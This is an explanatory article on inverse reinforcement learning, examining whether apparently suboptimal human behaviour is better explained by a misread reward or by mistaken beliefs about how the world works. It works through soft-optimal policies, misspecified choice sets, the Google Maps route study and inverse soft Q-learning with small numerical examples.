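# Wrong reward or wrong beliefs about dynamics as the explanation of suboptimal human behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning

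## How inverse reinforcement learning reads behaviour, and where an apparent mistake can come from

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm infers what a person wants from a record of what they do. It outputs a reward function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number according to how much the person values it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer specifies the reward and the algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, were the first to state the inverse problem formally, as extracting a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior". Economists had worked on a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement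 Learning*, survey both fields and find that their models of behaviour are nearly the same.

Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing largely because it is hard to write down by hand a reward for driving well or clearing a table. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

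Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish using the method to copy a skill from using it to find out what a person wants. For copying a skill, it hardly matters whether the inferred reward is what the person had in mind, as long as the copy works, but finding out what the person wants requires the right reward. For this second use, the word "optimal" in the original statement causes trouble, because people do things that look like mistakes. For example, a driver who takes the slow road home may like the view, think the fast road is closed, or have missed the turning. The driver is the demonstrator, whose behaviour is on record, and the observer is the algorithm or analyst that has to explain the detour.

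### States, actions and rewards

IRL models decisions using a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. At each step the world is in some state s. For the driver, the state is the junction she has reached and the traffic around her. She picks an action a, such as turning left, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and the action. These transition probabilities are the dynamics of the problem. Each step also brings a reward R(s, a, s′), which might include a small loss for every minute on the road and a small gain for a stretch along the river. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

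A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The demonstrator's policy describes their behaviour completely, but the observer usually has only samples from it, which are pairs of a state and the action the demonstrator took there. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected sum of discounted rewards.

To infer R from π, the observer needs an account of how R produced π, which Skalse and Abate call the behavioural model. The observer guesses a reward, computes the policy that the behavioural model predicts for it, compares the prediction with the recorded actions, and adjusts the guess until the two match as closely as possible. Rawat and Rust find this nested procedure in both fields. An outer loop searches over rewards, and an inner loop solves the decision problem again for each candidate. Several rewards usually remain possible even after a perfect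 fit. For example, doubling every reward never changes which policy is optimal.

The simplest behavioural model assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, which makes it brittle. A suboptimal action has probability zero under this model, so a single mistake forces the observer to rule out every reward for which that action is suboptimal. After enough mistakes, the only reward left may be a trivial one under which all policies are equally good.

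### The soft-optimal policy

Most current methods avoid this by making good actions likely instead of certain. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use the common form, which takes three lines:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

The first line is the soft-optimal policy. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including what follows from it. The exponential turns each value into a positive weight, and the division makes the weights add up to one. If there are two actions with values 1 and 0, the demonstrator takes the better one 73% of the time, and if their values are equal, it takes each one half the time.

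The second line is the soft Bellman equation. It calculates the value of an action by adding up contributions from the places the action might lead to. Each place contributes the reward for getting there plus the discounted value of being there, weighted by the probability of arriving.

The third line gives the value of being in a state, as a softened maximum over the available actions. For two actions worth 1 and 0, it comes to 1.31, which is more than the better action alone because it includes a bonus for randomness, or entropy. The demonstrator's choices are worth 0.73 on average, and their entropy adds 0.58. V and Q are defined in terms of each other, but when γ is below 1, repeated substitution converges to a single solution.

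*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) justifies the bonus for unpredictability on the grounds that it lets the algorithm model suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Every recorded action then has some probability, so no single mistake can rule out a candidate reward. Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption. They assume the driver always does what is best given everything she knows, including things the observer cannot see, such as a parcel she has to drop off. If those hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel, or extreme-value, distribution), her choices look to the observer exactly like the soft-optimal policy. The same formula can therefore describe the 27% of choices that go to the "worse" action either as mistakes or as choices made for good reasons the observer cannot see.

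The closely related Boltzmann-rational model applies the same exponential rule to the ordinary value of each action, calculated as though the person will choose perfectly from the next step on. The soft version above allows for imperfect choices later as well. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with two train journeys, one direct and the other slightly faster but with connections that could be missed. Someone who knows she is fallible has a reason to take the direct train, and the entropy bonus roughly captures that reason.

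Many versions also multiply Q by a constant, which *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) calls the rationality constant. When it is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows, she comes closer to choosing perfectly. The three lines above set it to 1, which fixes the unit of the inferred reward.

### What the observer takes for granted

Those equations don't require T to be the true dynamics. The driver picks a road based on where she expects it to lead, so her choice depends on the T she believes in, her internal dynamics. The real dynamics affect only where she ends up. Rawat and Rust hold the decision rule constant and write behaviour as a function of the discount factor, the reward and the beliefs about transitions. If the decision rule can vary too, the one observable output, behaviour, depends on four inputs, and an observer who wants to solve for the reward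 has to fix the other three.

Chan and colleagues simulate departures from optimal behaviour by altering one piece at a time of the ordinary Bellman update, in which the person always takes the best action. Softening the maximum gives noisy choice. Raising the transition probabilities to a power and rescaling them gives an illusion of control, because likely outcomes look closer to certain. With two possible outcomes and a power of 2, for example, a true chance of 90% becomes a believed chance of 98.8%. Shifting the probabilities towards valuable outcomes gives optimism, distorting the reward scale gives loss aversion, and lowering the discount factor γ gives short-sightedness. Each alteration changes the resulting policy but leaves the underlying reward the same.

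Standard IRL rules out nearly all of this by assumption. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* states that the Boltzmann-rational model needs a temperature (the paper's name for the rationality constant), a discount and the transition dynamics before inference can begin.

That paper (2024) treats all three as parameters that the observer can get wrong. Researchers often take the discount factor as known. They usually assume that the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics are correct, which economists call rational expectations. Reddy and colleagues point out that earlier work took T to be the true dynamics of the world and fitted only R. Their own method estimates a person's internal dynamics from tasks with known rewards.

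The assumption is attractive because, with enough recorded transitions, the observer can estimate the real dynamics directly, treat them as the demonstrator's beliefs, and then infer the reward. Rawat and Rust call it "a strong identifying assumption" and find that some methods make it without stating it. Model-free methods never estimate T. They use the recorded transitions directly in the calculation, and so tacitly substitute what happened for what the person expected to happen. One study that Rawat and Rust discuss applies such a method to serialised fiction. A reader decides whether to go on to the next chapter based on what she expects to find there, but the data contain only the chapter she actually got.

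### Whose model is wrong

In this literature, "misspecification", a mismatch between an assumed model and the truth, refers to two different failures. Reddy and colleagues use "internal model misspecification" to mean that the demonstrator has a false model of the world, and one of their examples is a driver who skids on an icy road. Skalse and Abate use the term for an observer's false model of the demonstrator.

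Either failure can occur without the other. If a driver underestimates the ice and an observer knows this, her skid need not mislead the observer about where she wanted to go. An observer can also misjudge a driver whose beliefs about the ice are correct, for example by underestimating her patience. But under rational expectations, the observer assumes that the driver's beliefs are true, so any false belief she holds makes the observer's model of her wrong too. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) uses this link. It represents a person's biases as a distorted transition model or a distorted discount factor in the soft Bellman equation, which an observer may then fail to include.

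The observer may also be wrong about the real dynamics. If the council closed the fast road this morning and the observer's map is a day old, the observer will mistake the driver's detour for a blunder.

### Three explanations of the same detour

Suppose the observer assumes that the driver wants to get home quickly, but she takes a slow road. On the reward explanation, she is acting well for a different reward, and the observer should revise the assumed one. On the dynamics explanation, she does want to get home quickly, but her internal dynamics differ from the real ones, so she believes the slow road is the fast one. On the planning explanation, the observer is right about both her reward and her beliefs, but she chose badly because of bias, limited foresight or noise.

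These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. Chan and colleagues class loss aversion as an irrationality, yet they note that their version is equivalent to solving the same problem with a transformed reward. Whether to call it a planning fault or a different reward depends on whether one thinks the person would endorse her aversion to losses on reflection. A low discount factor is also ambiguous, since it could be impatience, which is a preference, or a failure to think ahead. The optimism that Chan and colleagues simulate mixes reward into belief, because the person inflates the chance of an outcome in proportion to how much she would like it. According to Rawat and Rust, there is relatively little work on whether people fall short because they cannot optimise or because their beliefs are irrational.

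### Two buttons

A very small case makes the conflict exact. A person faces two buttons, L and R. Each press takes her to one of two places, A or B, where she collects a reward and the game ends, so there is no future to discount. Write p for her believed chance that L leads to A, and q for her believed chance that R leads to A. The value of pressing L is then p times the reward of A plus (1 − p) times the reward of B, and the value of pressing R is the same expression with q in place of p. Subtract one from the other and most of the terms cancel:

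value of L − value of R = (p − q) × (reward of A − reward of B)

Under the soft-optimal policy, this difference equals the log-odds of pressing L, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of L to the probability of R. If she presses L 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The observer therefore learns only that (p − q) times the difference in reward is 1.386.

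In reality L leads to A with probability 0.9, and R leads to A with probability 0.1. An observer who assumes rational expectations puts in p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, divides 1.386 by 0.8, and concludes that A is worth 1.73 more to her than B. But if she believes that the buttons are the other way round, then p is 0.1, q is 0.9, and the same division gives −1.73. She prefers B, by exactly as much as the first observer thought she preferred A. Other beliefs give other answers:

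| What she believes | L leads to A | R leads to A | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true chances | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.73 |
| She has more control than she does | 0.988 | 0.012 | 1.42 |
| She has less control than she does | 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.93 |
| The buttons make no difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | no value fits |
| The buttons are swapped | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.73 |

If the person misjudges how reliable the buttons are, the inferred preference becomes stronger or weaker, but it reverses only if she is wrong about which button does what. In the fourth row, she believes that the buttons are interchangeable, so she should press each half the time whatever she wants. Since she presses L 80% of the time, we can rule that belief out, at least if she is a soft-optimal chooser.

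Watching where she lands does not help the observer, because if she presses L 80% of the time, she reaches A 74% of the time, whatever she hoped for. Her landings are evidence about the wiring, and they bear on her beliefs only if she also sees them and learns from them. A real person who kept arriving at the wrong place would presumably realise her mistake before long, so the swapped belief is most plausible for the first few presses, or where she never finds out what her press did.

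The planning explanation also fits this record, but only if her planning is biased and not just noisy. Suppose the observer was sure from the start that she prefers B by 1.73 and that she knows the true chances. She should then press L only 20% of the time. More noise would raise that figure towards 50% but never past it, so random error cannot produce 80%. But if she has a habit of reaching for the left-hand button, and the habit adds 2.77 to the value of L at the moment of choice, the log-odds move from −1.386 to 1.386 and she presses L 80% of the time, even though she wants B and knows the true chances.

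## The case that the observer has the wrong reward

An observer who calls a detour a mistake has usually assumed that the driver cares about very few things, perhaps only getting home quickly. Drivers also care about hills, awkward junctions, the risk of a long delay and whether the road is pleasant. Similarly, someone who leaves a shelf half sorted may have a sore back, and someone who turns down a bet with a good average return may be unable to afford the loss. On the reward explanation, these people are doing well by their own standards.

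Route data give this argument some support. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg, Lange and colleagues, 2023) compared the routes people drove with routes computed for the same trips. The fastest route, by Google's predicted travel times, matched the driver's route exactly on only 38.9% of trips. It would be strange to conclude that drivers made mistakes on the other 61%. Hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised the figure to 42.8%, and a reward learned by IRL raised it to 49.6%. An exact match is a strict test, because the average drive crossed about 100 road segments and a single different turn counts as a miss.

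### Why analysts hold beliefs fixed

The rival account is that the drivers had false beliefs about the roads. This is often implausible when people are practised and the setting is familiar. A commuter who has driven home two thousand times has had every chance to learn which road is faster, unless she gave up on the fast road during roadworks five years ago and never tried it again. Even experts may have false beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite Anderson and colleagues (2025), who argue that professional tennis players play suboptimally because of distorted beliefs. Still, anyone who attributes behaviour to a false belief about an everyday matter has to explain why the belief lasted, whereas a preference for quiet roads needs no such explanation.

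Letting beliefs vary may also give the analyst too much freedom. For a problem with 100 states and four actions, Rawat and Rust count 300 free numbers in behaviour (three choice probabilities per state, which determine the fourth) and 40,000 entries in a full table of beliefs about transitions. An analyst who can fill in that table at will can make almost any behaviour look reasonable. If a driver takes a detour, for example, the analyst can always say she thought the road was closed, and her trips alone can't refute this. Rational expectations removes this freedom by fixing beliefs to the true dynamics, so the reward has to explain any behaviour that isn't due to noise.

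### What the observer may have left out

An observer can end up with the wrong reward in several ways, and each needs a different repair. For example, if the observer's list of features includes only minutes and miles, no weighting of them will reproduce a preference for the scenic river road, so the observer has to add a feature for scenery.

A reward family is too narrow when it includes the right features but can't combine them the way the person does. Suppose the driver has a train to catch in half an hour. She doesn't mind whether the drive takes ten minutes or twenty, but if it takes forty she will miss the train. A reward that subtracts the same amount for every minute can't express this, whatever the amount. The observer needs a more flexible formula rather than more features.

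Barnes and colleagues compared narrow and wide families of reward functions on the same drives in nine cities. A linear reward matched 45.5% of drives exactly, and a neural network, which can combine the features of each road nonlinearly, matched 46.3%. Giving every road segment its own adjustable number (360 million worldwide) matched 49.3%, and combining these numbers with the network matched 50.3%. So for these drivers the shape of the formula mattered little, and facts about particular roads that the general features had missed mattered more.

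The observer may also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) defines a person's choice set as the options she actually chooses among. It gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in bright wrapping because she never noticed a cheaper, larger packet in dull wrapping. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

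Under the soft-optimal policy, this error builds up quickly. The policy's denominator sums over every option in the choice set. If the bright packet is the only option, she buys it with probability 1 whatever she values, so the purchase is no evidence about her tastes. But suppose the robot wrongly includes the dull packet too, and starts with even odds on two hypotheses, that the bright packet is worth 1 more to her than the dull one or that it is worth 1 less. A purchase of the bright packet has probability 73% under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second, so each purchase multiplies the odds by about 2.7. After ten purchases, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 that she prefers the bright packet, even though the dull one was never an option. To fix this, the robot has to correct the list of options, not the reward.

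This case is similar to the dynamics explanation, because failing to notice the cheap packet is much like having a false belief about what she can get by going to that shelf. But if the shop had sold out of the cheap packet, her beliefs would be right and the robot would be wrong about the shop.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid worlds. A simulated person showed a robot a path past patches of lava, and the robot inferred how much she minded lava and delay. They sorted the errors into five classes, according to how the assumed and actual choice sets overlapped and whether the person had access to the best option. The median loss was zero in every class, because the error usually made the robot's chosen path no worse. The very large losses occurred when each set contained options missing from the other and the robot wrongly assumed that the best option was available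 to her. In the extreme case, her choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes she had, and the robot's estimate shifts towards the opposite of her true reward.

In another grid, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, since people tend to take "goal" to mean the end. The robot assumed that she had also considered, and rejected, a path that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. Her long walk through lava therefore looked like a preference, and the robot's estimate of her reward was badly wrong. A robot can easily catch this kind of mistake when the person picks an option it had assumed was unavailable, but here her path was among the options it assumed she had.

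### When no candidate reward fits

An observer can sometimes detect that its candidate rewards leave out something the person cares about. The usual Bayesian method divides a total probability of 1 among the candidates and shifts it towards those that fit best, so some candidate comes out ahead even if all of them fit badly. Bobu, Bajcsy, Fisac and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out that even methods that track uncertainty consider only which candidate is right, not whether any of them is. Their robot estimates how well its candidates can explain the person's behaviour and uses that confidence in deciding how to learn from it. One way to get such an estimate is to fit the rationality constant along with the reward. If even the best candidate needs a constant near zero, it explains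 the behaviour hardly better than chance, and a missing feature is one likely reason. Bobu and colleagues applied the method to a robot arm that learned from demonstrations and from physical corrections to its movements.

Suppose our driver takes the slow river road on 80 evenings out of 100, and the observer's candidate rewards differ only in how much she minds each extra minute. The best-fitting candidate, in which she doesn't mind at all, predicts about 50 evenings. The standard deviation of that count is about 5, so 80 is six standard deviations above the prediction. The observer can reject every candidate and should look for something that the river road has and the other road lacks.

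But the count would be the same if she usually believed the other road was closed. A bad fit shows that the observer's model of her is missing something, which need not be part of the reward.

### Indifference or inattention

A feature can also be on the observer's list of features and still get the wrong weight, because the person paid little attention to it while demonstrating. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the cup sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes far from it. Standard IRL treats this variation as a sign that she doesn't care about the laptop, though she may care a good deal and have had too much else to think about.

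The usual model has one rationality constant for the whole task. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

P(path) ∝ exp( Σ_i β_i · θ_i · φ_i(path) )

Here φ_i measures feature i along the path, θ_i is how much she values it, and β_i is how reliably she attends to it. The probability depends on β_i and θ_i only through their product. If that product is near zero, either she doesn't value the feature or she doesn't attend to it, and more demonstrations of the same sort won't show which.

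Their method therefore has the robot ask for new demonstrations when the demonstrator seems to have ignored a feature. To detect this, the robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with the variation among simulated demonstrators who either pursued the feature or ignored it. Its request names the feature, for instance by saying that it is unsure how to handle distance to the laptop. When the robot then fits the reward, it gives the original demonstrations little weight on that feature and relies mostly on the new ones.

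In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then received up to five new demonstrations. It recovered the reward better than a robot that asked about features at random when one feature was neglected. It was also better when two were neglected, but how much better depended on which two.

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm under three conditions, in which the robot gave no guidance, first showed what it had learned so far, or named the neglected feature. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while the reward got slightly worse with no guidance (−0.018) and after watching the robot (−0.016). Much of this difference came from the special weighting. Without it, the demonstrations people gave after the robot named the feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017, and when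 the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Naming the feature did lead people to vary their demonstrations more on the features the robot hadn't named. They did not report a lower workload. Five people preferred having the feature named, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance.

The researchers had told every participant beforehand that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right feature. The experiment therefore tested whether people can supply a missing preference when prompted, but not whether the method can distinguish an inattentive person from an indifferent one. That is the harder problem for anyone who takes variation to reflect reward.

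### What the Google Maps study assumes about travellers

The route study applies IRL successfully on a very large scale, so its treatment of beliefs matters. Barnes and colleagues model the road network as deterministic, so every turn leads where the map shows, and they predict travel times from past traffic. Their model doesn't represent what travellers believed about the roads or travel times. In effect, they assume rational expectations and treat Google's map and forecasts as the truth.

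That is more reasonable here than in most settings. The travellers were using the app's active navigation mode, so they had its directions in front of them and presumably its time estimates too. But the learned reward may partly reflect which routes the app suggested. The researchers also removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, which are the first trips one would check for mistakes. They acknowledge that, even after this cleaning, the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want.

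Some of the rewards fitted to single road segments clearly don't reflect what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a stretch of road as private property because it has a gate, which is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the algorithm fitted a large positive reward to the gated segment. In Spokane, the map wrongly showed a road as drivable, and the algorithm fitted a large negative reward to a segment with flexible posts on it. Barnes and colleagues found the Spokane case by looking for the largest per-segment rewards in the region. In both cases, the drivers knew the real road and the observer's map was wrong. The fitted rewards are still useful for recommending routes because they compensate for the map's errors.

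### A reward that fits everything

The main objection to the reward explanation is that an unrestricted reward can do this for any behaviour at all. Rawat and Rust give the formula:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

We can check this by putting the reward into the soft equations and supposing that every state has value V = 0. The future then adds nothing, so Q(s, a) is just log π(a | s). The softened maximum is the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities, which is log 1 = 0, as supposed. The soft-optimal policy is exp(log π), which equals π. The dynamics and the discount factor drop out, so the result holds whatever the world is like and whatever the person believes about it. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence for a reward explanation, because some reward would fit the behaviour perfectly even if the person's beliefs about the dynamics were badly wrong.

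For the person with two buttons, who presses L 80% of the time, this reward is −0.22 for pressing L and −1.61 for pressing R, so she prefers pressing L regardless of where it leads.

The objection also weakens the complaint that beliefs are too flexible. If she values A over B by 1.73 and is certain that L leads to A and R leads to B, her log-odds of pressing L are 1.73, so she presses it 85% of the time. No belief about the buttons could explain her pressing L 99% of the time, but a different reward could.

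Defenders of the reward explanation can reply by restricting the reward before they fit it. If the reward may depend only on the place where she lands, the same reward has to explain her behaviour under every arrangement of the buttons, and it can fail to. Economists similarly allow the reward only a few parameters, or fix the reward of one action in advance. In the study of serialised fiction, for example, Lee and colleagues (2026) set the reward for giving up the story to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. The restriction therefore needs support from evidence other than the fit.

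Prediction in a new setting can provide it. Suppose an experimenter tells the person how the buttons are really wired, and later swaps the wires and tells her that too. If she believes what she hears, the possible reasons for her original 80% lead to different predictions:

| Why she pressed L 80% of the time | Presses of L once she knows the true wiring | Presses of L once she knows the wires are swapped |
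|---|---|---|
| She wants A and knew the wiring | 80% | 20% |
| She wants B and had the wiring backwards | 20% | 80% |
| She likes pressing L | 80% | 80% |
| She wants B, knew the wiring, and reaches left out of habit | 80% | 98% |

Neither change separates all four accounts alone, but the two together do. (Here, as before, the habit adds 2.77 to the value of L.)

Models that assume rational expectations have passed tests of this general kind. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006) and Lee and colleagues, who fitted models to a control group and accurately predicted how a treatment group in a field experiment would change its behaviour. Such a result supports the reward and the assumption about beliefs together, since the prediction uses both.

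The Google Maps study is a weaker test. Barnes and colleagues split two weeks of trips by date, so they tested the learned reward on different days but the same roads. The per-segment numbers can't transfer to new roads, because each belongs to one segment. Accuracy fell when the researchers applied rewards learned in one region to another. They take this as a sign that preferences differ by region, but a reward that reflected local quirks of the map or the traffic forecasts would also do worse elsewhere.

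## The case that people act on a wrong model of the world

A beginner steering a canal boat often pushes the tiller towards the side she wants to go, and the boat turns the other way. An observer who assumes she knows how a tiller works will infer that she wants to hit the bank. More likely, she wants to stay in the middle of the canal and thinks the boat turns the way she pushes the tiller, in which case every push is sensible given what she believes.

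Reddy and colleagues argue that much suboptimal behaviour comes from a wrong model of the world. Actions that turn out badly may be close to optimal under the dynamics the person believes in. They write that most earlier models explain such actions by random noise, a known bias in planning or an attitude to risk. They cite Caramazza, McCloskey and Green (1981), who found that people's judgements about moving objects are closer to Aristotle's physics than to Newton's, because people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia.

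We can often tell a false belief from noise because random errors go in all directions, while a false belief produces consistent ones. Someone who thinks a canal boat turns the way she pushes the tiller, when it actually turns the opposite way, will make the same mistake on every stretch of canal. She runs into the right bank on a left-hand bend and the left bank on a right-hand bend. One false belief explains both collisions. To explain them by her reward, we would have to assume that she wants to reach the right bank at one bend and the left bank at the other.

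This account is most plausible when people use equipment they haven't had years to get used to. Reddy and colleagues, for example, consider people who operate robots remotely and may still find the controls unintuitive after some practice.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

The observer can use recorded transitions to estimate the real dynamics but not the internal dynamics, which describe the states the person expected her actions to lead to. The only evidence of those expectations is the actions she chose.

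The two buttons show how an observer can use this evidence. When the person pressed L 80% of the time, the observer learned only that (p − q) times the difference in reward was 1.386. Suppose an experimenter now pays her for reaching A, so that the observer knows A is worth 1.73 more to her than B. Then p − q must be 1.386 / 1.73, or 0.8, which agrees with the true wiring. If the experimenter instead pays her the same amount for reaching B and she still presses L 80% of the time, then p − q is −0.8, and she believes the buttons are wired the opposite way. In both cases the observer still knows only the difference between p and q. A difference of 0.8 could mean she thinks L leads to A 90% of the time and R 10%, or 100% and 20%.

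Reddy and colleagues therefore work in two stages. The observer first estimates the person's beliefs from tasks where the reward is known, then uses those beliefs to infer what she wants in other tasks.

### Inverse soft Q-learning

Their algorithm for the first stage is inverse soft Q-learning. The observer has demonstrations of n tasks and knows the reward R_i for each task i. For the boat, each task might be to steer to a different mooring post.

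Each task has its own value function, Q_i, because a push of the tiller that is good for reaching one post may be bad for reaching another. But all the tasks share one internal dynamics model, T_φ, because the woman's idea of what the tiller does is the same whichever post she is heading for. Here φ stands for the model's adjustable numbers.

The observer can adjust each Q_i until the soft-optimal policy makes the recorded actions likely. On its own this would reveal nothing about her beliefs, since some set of values will reproduce almost any actions. The soft Bellman equation supplies the link, because it ties the value of an action to the consequences that she expects. The Bellman error measures how far the values depart from it:

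δ_i(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) − Σ_s′ T_φ(s′ | s, a) · [R_i(s, a, s′) + γ V_i(s′)]

Ideally, the observer would find the values and beliefs that make the recorded actions most likely while keeping this error at exactly zero for every task, state and action. Reddy and colleagues approximate this by adding the squared error to the quantity they minimise:

cost = − Σ_i Σ_(s,a) recorded in task i log π_i(a | s) + (ρ / 2) · Σ_i Σ_all s,a δ_i(s, a)²

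The first term is large when the values make the recorded actions unlikely. The second is large when no single set of beliefs could justify the values, and it covers every state and action, including those the person never tried. The constant ρ sets the weight of the second term. If ρ is too small, the values can fit the actions without corresponding to any beliefs.

With the two buttons, suppose A is worth 1.73 and B is worth 0, and the algorithm starts from the belief that each button leads to A half the time. Both buttons then have an expected reward of 0.87. Her 80% preference for L requires the buttons' values to differ by 1.39, so the algorithm can't minimise both the misfit and the Bellman error under these beliefs. It can reduce their total by changing the beliefs. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the expected rewards are 1.56 and 0.17, which differ by 1.39, and both terms are as small as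 they can be.

Inverse soft Q-learning avoids the usual nested procedure by adjusting the values and the beliefs together in small steps. It can therefore use neural networks for the values and handle continuous states, such as the position and speed of a boat.

Continuous states require two approximations. The algorithm can't add up errors over infinitely many states, so Reddy and colleagues check the Bellman error only at a sample of states and actions, collected by acting at random in the real environment. They also make the internal model deterministic, meaning that it predicts one next state for each action. In these tasks, the model can therefore represent a person's mistaken beliefs about what an action does but not her uncertainty about it.

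### Why one task is not enough

With demonstrations of only one task, the observer can explain the actions by an absurd belief. Suppose the woman always steers for the same mooring post. The observer can say that, at each point on the canal, she expected whatever she did to take her straight to the post. Reddy and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which the internal model predicts the best possible next state whatever the person does. Taken literally, this would make all her actions equally good, and she would choose among them at random. To fit the record, the model has to predict the best outcome only for the actions she took.

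Such beliefs are much harder to sustain across several tasks, because one internal model has to explain the actions in all of them. In a grid of 49 squares with four actions, where any square may be the target, a deterministic model can assign at most four next squares to each position, so it can't send the person directly to all 49 targets. To explain why she presses the same button for a whole group of targets, the model must have that button lead to a square on the way to all of them, and a neighbouring square usually is.

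Reddy and colleagues also restrict what she could believe, by means of an action-intent prior. They suppose that when she takes action a, she expects what some action really does, though perhaps a different action from the one she took:

T_φ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b T_real(s′ | s, b) · f_φ(b | s, a)

Here f_φ(b | s, a) is the weight she gives, in state s, to the idea that action a has the effect that action b really has. The observer estimates f_φ and calculates her internal dynamics from it. If she believes the tiller steers the opposite way from how it really does, f_φ matches a push to the left with the real effect of a push to the right.

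This rules out the absurd beliefs, because she can expect to reach only states that some real action can reach in one step. It also leaves less to estimate. For the grid, a full table of beliefs has 9,604 entries (49 squares × 4 actions × 49 possible next squares), while a table of intended actions has 784.

But the prior also excludes some ordinary mistakes. In the two-button example, her believed chance of reaching A has to be a mixture of the real chances, 0.9 and 0.1. Under this prior, she can believe that the buttons are swapped or make no difference, but not that L leads to A 98.8% of the time, as she did under the illusion of control. The prior also excludes a driver who expects to take a road that doesn't exist.

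### Using the estimated beliefs

Once the observer has estimated the person's beliefs, the most direct way to use the estimate is to run ordinary IRL with the internal dynamics in place of the real ones. If the observer correctly infers that the woman thinks the tiller works the opposite way, then pushes that steer the boat towards the bank count as evidence that she wants to stay away from it.

A machine can also use the estimate to help her without inferring a reward at all. Reddy and colleagues call this internal-to-real dynamics transfer. The machine intercepts her action, works out what she expected it to do, and carries out whichever real action comes closest to doing that. If she takes action a_h in state s, the machine takes the action

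a* = argmin_a D_KL( T_φ(s′ | s, a_h) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For each possible next state, the machine divides the probability she expected by the real probability and takes the logarithm. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the probability she expected. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and large if an outcome she thought likely is in fact unlikely.

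Suppose the person with two buttons mistakenly believes their effects are swapped and presses L. She expects to reach A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. If the machine presses L, the probabilities are reversed and the divergence is 1.76. If it presses R, the probabilities match her expectations and the divergence is zero, so the machine presses R. This correction doesn't require information about whether she wanted A or B, but it does require an accurate model of her beliefs. If she had known the true wiring, pressing R would have undone a good choice.

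### Simulated users with false beliefs

Reddy and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated users, because an experimenter knows exactly what a simulated user believes. In the simplest test, the user moved around a 7×7 grid with four buttons, each of which moved the user one square in a different direction. The user got a large bonus for reaching the target, some reward for getting closer to it, and a large penalty for leaving the grid. Each of the 49 squares was the target in one task, and the algorithm received 1,000 demonstrations of each task it trained on.

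They gave the users false beliefs by scrambling the labels on the buttons. For some users the scramble was the same everywhere, so the "left" button might always move them down. For others it depended on their position, so "left" might move them down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half. The users chose nearly optimally for the labels they believed in, so they made mistakes in the actual grid.

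The algorithm recovered the users' beliefs more accurately as it received more training tasks. It did much better when the scramble was the same everywhere. The action-intent prior helped in that case but had mixed effects when the scramble changed from place to place. When Reddy and colleagues used the estimated beliefs to correct the users' actions, the users reached their targets more often.

A second test had continuous states and a more natural mistake. The user had to use four arrow keys to move a point to a target inside a square one unit wide. In the simulation, each press changed the point's velocity by 0.01, and the point kept moving until another press slowed it. The user ignored inertia and believed that each press moved the point by 0.01.

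Starting from rest, the user expects ten presses of the right arrow to move the point by 0.10, but they move it by 0.45. By then the point is travelling at 0.10 per step, so stopping it would take ten presses of the left arrow. Without help, these users made the point swing back and forth around the target or fly out of the square.

The algorithm correctly inferred from demonstrations of 49 tasks that the user expected velocity to drop to zero after each step and each press to act directly on position. With internal-to-real transfer, the user tended to go straight to the target.

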